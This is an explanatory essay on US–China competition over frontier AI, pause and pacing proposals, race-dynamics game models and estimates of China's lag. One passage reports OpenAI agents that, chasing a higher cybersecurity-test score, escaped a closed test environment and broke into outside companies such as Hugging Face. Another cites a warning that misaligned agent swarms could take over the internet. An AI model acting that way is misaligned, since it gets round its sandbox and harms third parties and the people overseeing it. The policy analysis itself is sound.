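# Competition between states and intelligence agencies over AI, and whether a pause in development is feasible

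## What states are competing for and what a pause would stop

The United States and China both treat advanced artificial intelligence as a source of military and economic power. Since 2023, a growing number of researchers have asked developers to temporarily slow or stop work on the strongest systems, and in 2026 the heads of several companies that build those systems joined them. The most common objection is that a rival would carry on. The strength of that objection depends on what the systems are, how developers make them, and which of several quite different proposals is meant by "pause".

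### How developers make a frontier model

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models write text and computer code, do mathematics and, increasingly, act as agents, carrying out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The leading models come from a few American companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI also build large models. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are behind them, and publish many of their models for anyone to download.

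A developer needs data, mostly text, and compute, meaning chips, data centres and electricity. In the first stage, pre-training, the developer runs trillions of tokens (word fragments) through the model, which predicts each next token. Software then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, so that its next predictions are slightly better. Engineers measure the size of such a run in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb puts the total at six times the number of weights times the number of tokens. A model with a trillion weights and 20 trillion tokens of data would take about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A hundred thousand chips, each doing 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would finish that in about four weeks.

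Post-training comes next, and much of it is now reinforcement learning. The developer gives the model tasks that a program can score, such as writing software that must pass a set of tests, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Running the finished model also takes compute, and a company can use copies of it to do its own research.

A pause would have to stop different things at each stage of development. Limits on compute can target physical objects, because data centres are large and advanced chips are scarce. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most important controllable factor in whether China closes the gap. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a United Nations panel's figures that the United States has roughly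 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. Model weights, by contrast, are a file, and anyone who copies the file has the model. A rule that counted only pre-training FLOP would still let a developer improve its models through reinforcement learning or by using AI to develop better methods. This is presumably why AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) treats post-training and autonomous AI research as separate things to restrict.

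### Why governments care

Cyber operations are the most immediate reason states compete over AI. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. A state with such a model can break into its rivals' networks and fix the flaws in its own. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, there were reports by June that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, to work on offensive cyber operations. The same month the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models.

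Armed forces want AI for weapons that select targets or steer themselves, and intelligence agencies want it to translate, sort and connect far more intercepted material than their analysts could read. According to Tanner and colleagues, President Trump's June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security called for updating the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days and for ending contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products.

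States also have money at stake. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) put the share of the American stock market tied to expectations about AI at roughly 40%. A government that halted development would halt a large part of its own investment boom. Anthropic has also argued at length that the political system in which the most capable AI first appears will shape the rules for its use everywhere. American developers would benefit commercially if the US government believed this, but the argument could still be true.

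### How fast the field is moving

The question became urgent in 2026 because AI progress sped up and the main cause seems to be automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of building better AI systems. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* gives figures that Anthropic reported in June: its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's systems, up from low single digits before early 2025, and its engineers shipped about eight times as much code per quarter as a few years earlier. Volume of code is a poor measure of research progress. Better evidence came on 5 November from METR, an independent evaluator whose staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that the company was improving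 its models on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and its guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. These figures are uncertain. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 once other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Still, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

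### The different things people call a pause

Strictly, a pause means that developers stop making frontier AI more capable, either for a set time or until set conditions are met. People use the word much more broadly in public debate.

A company can pause development without anyone else's agreement. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that a security breach in July 2026 forced the company to pause its model training. In a June 2026 report quoted in *What's Happening Now*, Anthropic said that a single lab could stop immediately, but that this "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation it thought was missing. Anthropic was itself a front-runner and had an interest in that conclusion. Still, it is hard to dispute that another company would take the lead if several were close together.

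A government can stop AI development by every company on its territory with a law or an order, without a treaty. This would remove the rivalry between domestic companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, leaving only the rivalry with foreign developers. People tend to overlook this option and go straight to discussing a global agreement, but mtslive asks directly in *America First* whether the United States could slow down alone.

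In a joint halt, developers in more than one country stop together, under terms that each can check. Anthropic asked for the option of such a halt in its June report. Quartz (2026) describes a mechanism through which leading developers and governments could collectively slow or temporarily pause frontier work. The companies would agree in advance on the conditions for starting and ending the pause.

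Pacing means deliberately slowing frontier development without stopping it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have done so. A pacing agreement is easier for a company to accept than a halt, but it may well be harder to check. Inspectors would have to judge how fast development is moving, whereas under a halt they would only have to detect forbidden work.

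The last proposal, backed by some campaigners, is for governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence until certain conditions are met, while ordinary AI work continues. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who supports the idea, says it is neither a ban nor a moratorium in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures first. The prohibition could last a very long time, because it has no end date and nobody knows how to make such a system safe. It would also require someone to judge how close a given model is to superintelligence, which no one can do with much precision.

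### From the 2023 letter to the September 2026 call

The demand for a pause first reached a wide public in March 2023, with the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. If that did not happen, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. Fortune (2023) noted that the letter did not explain how verification would work. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested a threshold on training compute, as a rough proxy for a model's power, and conceded that the institutions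 it called for would take longer than six months to build.

No general pause followed. Amodei now says that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This argument seems fair for laboratory research but weaker for institutions, because the 2023 letter also included calls for oversight and tracking of large pools of compute, and that work did not have to wait for better models.

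In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that AI posed a risk of extinction. The next large appeal, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, came on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be done safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supports it. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists a mixed group of supporters, including Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon, Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Signatures later passed 134,000. The institute also released a poll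 in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence before scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The institute's president interpreted the poll as showing that 95% do not want a race to superintelligence, but it measured support for the unregulated status quo, which 5% favoured, rather than opposition to a race.

Until the summer of 2026, most of the pressure had come from outside the companies. On 4 June Anthropic published its report on AI that improves itself. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its agents, trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, had escaped a closed test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A week later employees of the leading labs published the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz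 (thezvi) counted 1,224 signers, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the text. By one tally from the first evening, about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's.

The letter's signers said that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that expects superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone,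 complained that the letter was soft-pedalling. Mowshowitz thought the vagueness was deliberate and correct, because people who disagreed about how bad things were could all sign.

Amodei went further on 12 September, writing in an essay that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models. A few days earlier, the researcher Jacob Coxon had quit Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Amodei cited AI's growing part in building its successors and the Hugging Face break-in. He warned that within six to twelve months, a more capable but equally misaligned swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet. Slowing down, he argued, could give safety researchers another year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. His plan started with outside evaluators inside each company, which Anthropic adopted at once, followed by limits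 agreed among companies in democracies and then coordination with authoritarian governments. Isaac (2026) reports in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed the call. Others suspected a bid for market position. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, quotes the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who read the essay as a case for ending open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic.

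*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and the first reason it gives is that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

### The reply that a rival would not stop

The standard objection to every proposal above is that a country that stops will be overtaken. AI Frontiers sets out a fuller version in order to rebut it. In that version, the United States could slow its own companies but could not make sure that China was slowing too, and so would have "no choice but to race". The employees' letter partly concedes this when it describes the pressure on each country. After Amodei's September essay, Anthropic's policy chief, Sarah Heck, called for blocking sales of the most advanced chips to China.

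The Future of Life Institute answered the objection in 2023 by saying that six months is not long enough for others to catch up. That holds only while the lead, the time by which one country's best models are ahead of another's, is longer than the pause. If a rival needs nine months to match the leader's current models and the leader pauses for six, its lead shrinks to three months, provided that the rival keeps its pace. The rival might slow down if it has been learning from the leader's newest models and no new ones appear, or speed up if it has automated its own research. If both sides pause, the lead need not shrink, but each has to know that the other has really stopped. As mtslive observes, the case for needing China's agreement rests on the premise that China would otherwise overtake the United States.

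## How fear of a rival drives state AI programmes

A government's fear that its rival would not pause AI development can make the rival less likely to pause. In what international relations scholars call the security dilemma, steps that one state takes for its own safety make its rival less safe, so both arm, and each takes the other's arming as proof that it was right to worry. AI may give the state with the best systems a decisive military advantage, neither government can know what the other would do with that advantage, and a state that falls behind may never catch up. So each speeds up, which gives the other a reason to do the same, even if neither wants to dominate the other.

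### The argument for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the argument most forcefully in June 2024, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to provide billions of automated scientists and engineers, who would make a century of military progress in less than a decade. He compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, and it was well dug in, but the American-led coalition had a technological lead of perhaps 20 to 30 years. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

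Aschenbrenner thinks that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give a state a decisive military advantage, and that a few months might be enough if AI began to improve itself very quickly. He does not think nuclear weapons would protect the losing state, because better sensors could find its submarines, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage its launchers, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile. On what China would do with such power, he writes, "I genuinely do not know the intentions of the CCP" (the Chinese Communist Party), but he cites the party's record in Xinjiang and Hong Kong and its designs on Taiwan as reasons not to risk letting it gain that power.

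He dismisses a treaty banning superintelligence as fanciful. He argues that any government that took superintelligence seriously enough to sign one would also understand how much it could gain by building it, and that breakout, a secret or open return to forbidden development, would be too easy. In a footnote he contrasts this with the nuclear treaties of the 1980s, which left each side with thousands of warheads, so a crash programme by one side would not have overturned the balance. A ban on superintelligence is more like a ban on all nuclear weapons, under which the first state to cheat would gain an enormous advantage.

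Aschenbrenner wants the United States to have a long lead over China so that it has time to make its systems safe. With a two-year lead, it could stop for six months at a critical moment to do this. Once it was clearly going to win, it could offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for accepting safety rules. With a two-month lead, it would have no margin, and Aschenbrenner expects both sides would then race "no holds barred". His argument therefore makes a close race one of the worst outcomes and supports racing only for a country that can get well ahead.

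### Where the premises are weak

The Gulf War comparison is weaker than it seems, because the coalition won with equipment it had already built and trained with, whereas a country with better AI would at first have only better designs. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note the sceptics' point that even brilliant ideas have to get through procurement and production. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear arsenal even against an attacker with superintelligence. In an autumn 2025 column, *China, the United States, and the AI Race*, Froman asks what could happen in six months to put the first country in a categorically different position from the second.

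Nobody can settle whether AI would give a state this advantage, because nobody has built such a system. Rendall and colleagues compare people speculating about it to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. Still, the advantage does not have to be real to create a security dilemma. A government may act in a crisis because it believes its rival is about to acquire the means to disarm it, however good Fearon's countermeasures are.

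Uncertainty about intentions affects both sides. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) notes that Amodei called that year for democracies to achieve "robust military superiority" through AI and wrote of an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. A planner in Beijing who read that could easily make Aschenbrenner's argument with the countries swapped.

Aschenbrenner believes that falling behind is irreversible, but he also believes that China could easily steal what the American companies know, which would let it catch up. He therefore wants the companies to lock down their laboratories. Katzke and Futerman argue that success would bring a different danger, because a rival that can neither match a project nor steal from it has a reason to attack it, perhaps with cyber weapons or a limited strike on data centres and chip factories. The leader could avoid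 this only if its rival had not noticed what was at stake, if the project stayed secret, or if the rival thought it might win anyway. In the first case, the leader would have no one to race against. The second is hard to achieve when a project needs so much electricity and construction. In the third, the rival's good chance of winning would leave the leader no time for safety.

This argument is clever but probably overstates the risk of attack. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless, and they expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They think the danger would rise if one side's AI were visibly improving itself rapidly. The two countries could also come into conflict over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

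Katzke and Futerman also object that an American victory might not preserve the democracy it was meant to defend. If an AI system could overpower foreign armies, the few people who controlled it could also overpower their own country's institutions. Aschenbrenner replies only that he hopes Americans would use the power wisely.

### What a race does to safety

A race can be dangerous even if no one ever attacks anyone, because being careful takes time. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this danger, in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's AI then works with probability s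 and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s, whatever precautions the losers took.

A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − e to each of the other teams, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. They all choose the same safety level, s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than letting another team win. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain equals the loss when s = μ/(en), so the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero once μ is larger than en.

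If every team knows every other team's capability, only the gap Δ between the best team and the runner-up matters. The leader can choose a safety level of up to Δ/e. Above that level, the runner-up would find it worth cutting corners to overtake. The model's formulas give these chances of disaster for some simple cases.

| Teams, enmity and maximum capability | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | All teams know all capabilities |
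|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

These percentages are useful only for comparison with one another, not as forecasts. More enmity always raises the risk. More teams usually raise it too, except when skill counts for a lot and each team knows only its own ability, because then only weak teams gamble, and a weak team seldom wins against many others. Risk falls as μ grows, because cutting corners then gives a team less of an advantage. Surprisingly, risk is lowest when teams don't know even their own ability. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI research in 2013 was close to that state, since people knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Developers now know far more about which methods work.

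Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped the assumption that the best score always wins. In their two-state model, a higher score only improves a state's odds, and a parameter m, which they call decisiveness, sets by how much. A state whose score is half a point higher wins 62% of the time when m is 1 and 99% when m is 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous.

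The change largely reverses the finding about information. A state that learns its rival's capability may discover that the two are far apart, and relax, or that they are nearly level, and cut safety sharply to get ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the calming effect is larger unless the race is highly decisive. Their historical example is the atomic bomb. Einstein later said that he would have done nothing to support it if he had known that Germany would fail. Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the loser's conduct affect the risk, and find that the race becomes more dangerous the more the loser's carelessness matters. This assumption seems more realistic for AI, since a country that came second would still run powerful systems of its own.

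### A game of racing or pausing

In both models, a disaster is never worse than the most severe defeat. Many people who want a pause think a disaster would be far worse, and a simple game shows how much that matters. Two states each choose to race or to pause. For illustration, winning alone is worth 10 to a state, a joint pause 7, losing to a rival 2, and a catastrophe −100 to each. The chance that racing ends in catastrophe is p.

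If the rival pauses, a state that races can expect 10 × (1 − p) − 100 × p, which is 10 − 110p. A state that also pauses gets 7, so pausing is the better response when p is above 3/110, or about 2.7%.

If its rival races, a state that pauses can expect a payoff of 2 − 102p, because it loses the race and would still be hit by any catastrophe the rival caused. If the state races too, its expected payoff is 6 − 106p, which is always more, assuming that the two racers have equal chances of winning and are together no more dangerous than one.

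When p is below 2.7%, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer a joint pause. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and promises do not solve it, because each state would break its promise even if it were sure the other would keep its own. Only a change in the payoffs helps, such as a penalty for cheating. When p is above 2.7%, a state that is sure its rival will pause wants to pause too. A joint pause and a race are then both stable outcomes. Each state lacks assurance that the other will pause, but it needs less assurance as the danger rises. In this table, a joint pause is always worth 7.

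| Chance of catastrophe (p) | Racing alone | Both racing | Pausing alone | Confidence in the rival's restraint that makes pausing worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.9 | 4.9 | 1.0 | No level is enough |
| 3% | 6.7 | 2.8 | −1.1 | 93% |
| 5% | 4.5 | 0.7 | −3.1 | 60% |
| 10% | −1.0 | −4.6 | −8.2 | 31% |

The thresholds depend on the assumptions. If a state valued a joint pause at only 3, perhaps because it expected to win the race, it would prefer that pause to racing alone only if p exceeded 6.4%. Competition may also make racing more dangerous, as the model of Armstrong and colleagues suggests. If two racers were twice as likely as one to cause a catastrophe, a state would do better to pause once p exceeded 3.6%, even if its rival kept racing.

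Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence is a trust dilemma, their name for a game in which mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable outcomes. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10, mutual racing 1, racing alone 2 and restraint alone 0. With those values, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival has more than a one-in-nine chance of doing the same, so they think verification of compliance could be far from perfect. But they largely assume this result by giving racing alone such a low value. They justify that value by citing the risks of war, loss of control and tyranny at home, and a government that did not believe in those risks would choose different values. They also concede that, without an agreement, a state may build a system it thinks has a 10% chance of destroying it if it sees a 20% chance that its rival will otherwise build one.

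Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and vary the harm a catastrophe would do, measured against the value of winning safely. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race, with little doubt that superintelligence is possible, their formulas imply that both race if the harm is less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, each state pauses only if it is confident enough that the other will too. Above that, each pauses whatever the other does.

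Roussel and colleagues describe another possible outcome when one state is well ahead, which they call subversion. The leader, fearing catastrophe and confident of its position, pauses, while the laggard sees its chance and races. This is a reason to doubt that an American pause would bring China along by example. There are reasons to be careful with the model, though. A state that "pauses" in it can still win the race, so the term describes slow and careful development. The game is also played only once, whereas a real pause would give each side a new opportunity to cheat every month. And two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for the prohibition they find rational.

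The outcome of all these games depends on how great leaders believe the danger is. Roussel and colleagues cite surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes. With the payoffs used here, leaders who agreed with those researchers would seek assurance. Leaders who put the risk at 1% would race, and no inspection regime would change their minds unless it came with penalties.

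### Is China running the same race?

The games assume that both states want the same prize. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued in 2021 that "arms race" was the wrong term, because AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity and military spending on it did not resemble spending in past arms races. He still worried that fear of falling behind would push armed forces to deploy systems before testing them properly.

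Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology fellow at the Asia Society who worked in China for nearly two decades, goes further, calling the claim that China would win if America slowed down "complete BS" in *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast from the summer of 2026. He says Beijing wants AI that is good enough in as many industries as possible, and that only one or two Chinese laboratories think about general intelligence as Silicon Valley does. By his account, the government neither knew nor cared about DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund, until its models became famous in early 2025, and officials then told off its founder for giving away something so good. His best evidence that China is not sprinting for superintelligence is that Beijing declined Washington's offer to sell it Nvidia's H200 chips, although he thinks they perform about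 twice as well as Huawei's.

Other evidence is consistent with the view that China is not racing for superintelligence. Froman reports that Chinese factories installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, while American factories installed about 34,000. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They quote the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who judges that the story of a Chinese race for dominance through superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

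Graylin overstates parts of his case. He points out that Chinese regulators have checked more than 700 models before release, but the rules he describes cover propaganda, labelling, addictive products and harm to users, so they do not show that Beijing would accept a limit on how capable its models become. He also doubts that AI will improve itself fast enough to give anyone a decisive lead, because, he argues, real discoveries need experiments. METR's November estimate that AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research weakens that argument for software, though it is little evidence about weapons. Some Chinese ambitions are also large. Roussel and colleagues mention that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap to superintelligence in 2025, backed by more than $53 billion.

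Graylin attributes Beijing's refusal of the H200 chips to a wish for technological independence, which it values above reaching a benchmark a few months sooner. That is a security motive, and American policy strengthened it. He recalls that the day after Washington imposed its chip restrictions, Chinese officials were phoning his friends in the semiconductor business to offer money and customers. Rules requiring data centres to buy some Chinese chips followed. Washington's attempt to protect itself made Beijing feel less safe, and China began to build what the restrictions were supposed to deny it. This is good evidence of a security dilemma over chips. The evidence of one over superintelligence is much weaker, but Rendall and colleagues fear that American talk of a race could create one there too.

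### Security or profit

Official plans combine security and economic motives. China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, issued by the State Council in July 2017, described AI as a new focus of international competition and linked it to national security. It aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and its industrial targets included a core AI industry worth a trillion yuan by that year. The Trump administration's plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, described dominance in AI as a matter of national security and promised to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers".

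The Chinese document reads like the plan of a country that is catching up, with dates and output figures. The American one is about staying ahead, and it mostly recommends that the state interfere less with companies. In both, the security and commercial arguments support each other, so the wording doesn't show which motive came first.

Judging by the spending, profit seems to set the pace of AI development in the United States. Graylin puts American spending on AI at over a trillion dollars a year, against $50 billion to $80 billion in China. Most of the American money comes from companies that hope to earn it back from customers. Froman thinks American AI took the form of consumer apps and business software because those offered near-term profits. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence, but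 Katzke and Futerman found at the end of that year that the idea had had little influence on military or industrial policy. In June 2025, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* quoted David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, defining victory in commercial terms, as when "the whole world consolidates around the American tech stack".

Companies also gain from the fear. According to Axios, the federal government had so little interest in regulating AI because of worry about China. Rendall and colleagues note that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry, and compare it to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and something to sell exaggerated a foreign threat. They acknowledge that some lobbyists probably believe what they say.

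Cases in which security and profit conflict provide better evidence. When Washington let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China, it put sales ahead of the lead that Aschenbrenner thinks the free world needs to survive. But the chip controls have cost Nvidia business, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has called them a failure. The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic in June 2026 restricted the company's newest products, and Graylin says that OpenAI soon had to seek government approval for each customer of a new model. A government that used security only as an excuse would not have imposed these restrictions.

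The most likely explanation is that investors and competing companies drive frontier AI development in the United States, while fear of China determines how far the government will restrain those companies and whom they may sell to. A halt imposed by American law alone would therefore end the commercial pressure but not the fear. Congress and the White House would have little reason to enact such a law as long as they believed that China was close behind and still developing AI.

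## How large the American lead is and what keeps it open

In 2026, estimates of how far China was behind the United States in AI ranged from a couple of weeks to nine months. The gap did change during the year as both countries released several strong models, but much of the variation comes from people measuring different things.

### Turning test scores into months

Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. A benchmark stops being useful once the best models get nearly everything right. The *Epoch Capabilities Index*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, therefore combines many benchmarks into a single scale. On this scale, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet of June 2024 scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 scores 150.

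Epoch AI measures the American lead in months by taking the best Chinese model on a given day and calculating how long ago an American model first outscored it by more than one point. Measured daily from 2023 to the end of 2025, the Chinese lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It peaked in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which was then 14 months old.

The three-year average is more reliable than the figure for any one day, which can shift by months with a small change in one model's score. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, one of the best Chinese models at the end of 2025, scored 145.3. The best American models were at about that level until 16 April 2025, when OpenAI released o3, which scored 146.8. By this method, China was eight and a half months behind on 31 December. If Qwen3-Max had scored half a point more, o3 would have counted as its equal, and the lag would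 have been two or three months shorter. Epoch's margin of error for Qwen3-Max spans 13 points.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, published in May 2026, put the model about eight months behind the frontier. It was the strongest Chinese model that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing centre, had tested. CAISI used a method from educational testing to estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. On the resulting scale, every 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 12 times as good. It would solve about 93% of the tasks on which DeepSeek's model had an even chance.

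The benchmarks DeepSeek chose suggested a lag of only two months, while CAISI's suggested eight. The two sets of results differ mostly on tests that developers cannot practise for. On three mathematics competitions, DeepSeek's model scored 96% or 97%, almost level with GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which the model rewrites a program in another programming language, it scored 44%, against 78% for GPT-5.5. CAISI's estimate is more believable. Although CAISI is part of a government with a stake in the answer, it chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to rule out a faulty set-up.

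### The estimates since the summer

In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and some observers concluded that the American lead was gone. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who wrote that the model had overturned the "conventional wisdom" that China was six to eight months behind.

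A week after the release, the British and American testing institutes published a joint check of the model's hacking ability, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test measures whether a model can build a working attack from a known security flaw. Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi's overall score was 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. Mowshowitz adds in *On Kimi K3* that the model's preliminary and unofficial score on Epoch's index was exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. Kimi K3 was a very good model, but about as good as the progress of earlier Chinese models suggested it would be.

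There is better evidence that the lag shortened in 2026. Nearly all the leading Chinese models have open weights, which anyone can download, while the best American models are closed, so the gap between open and closed models is a fair proxy for the gap between the countries. In May, Epoch AI estimated that open models had been an average of four months behind since January. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a similar change in cyber skills, with a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

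But a lag in months can shrink without the follower getting any closer in ability, if the leader speeds up. The four-month lag Epoch AI found corresponded to eight points on its index. American models would have needed seven months to gain eight points at the rate of 14 points a year that Epoch had measured since September 2024. If they gained them in four, the frontier was rising by about 24 points a year, and some of the apparent Chinese catch-up is probably American acceleration.

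By late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) was reporting a possible Chinese lag of up to nine months, which it linked to export controls, China's still-maturing chips and a crackdown on copying from American models.

Other published figures give the gap as a percentage, which is much less useful. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford University's AI Index had found a gap of 2.7% between the countries' best models. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June, down from 9% in May. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, gave about 3% in October and called it the lowest on record, although Stanford's figure six months earlier was lower. These numbers clearly come from different scales. A percentage gap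 also narrows automatically as the best models approach full marks, and nobody can convert it into lead time, which is what a pause would use up.

For released models, a lag of somewhere between four and nine months is a reasonable estimate for the end of 2026.

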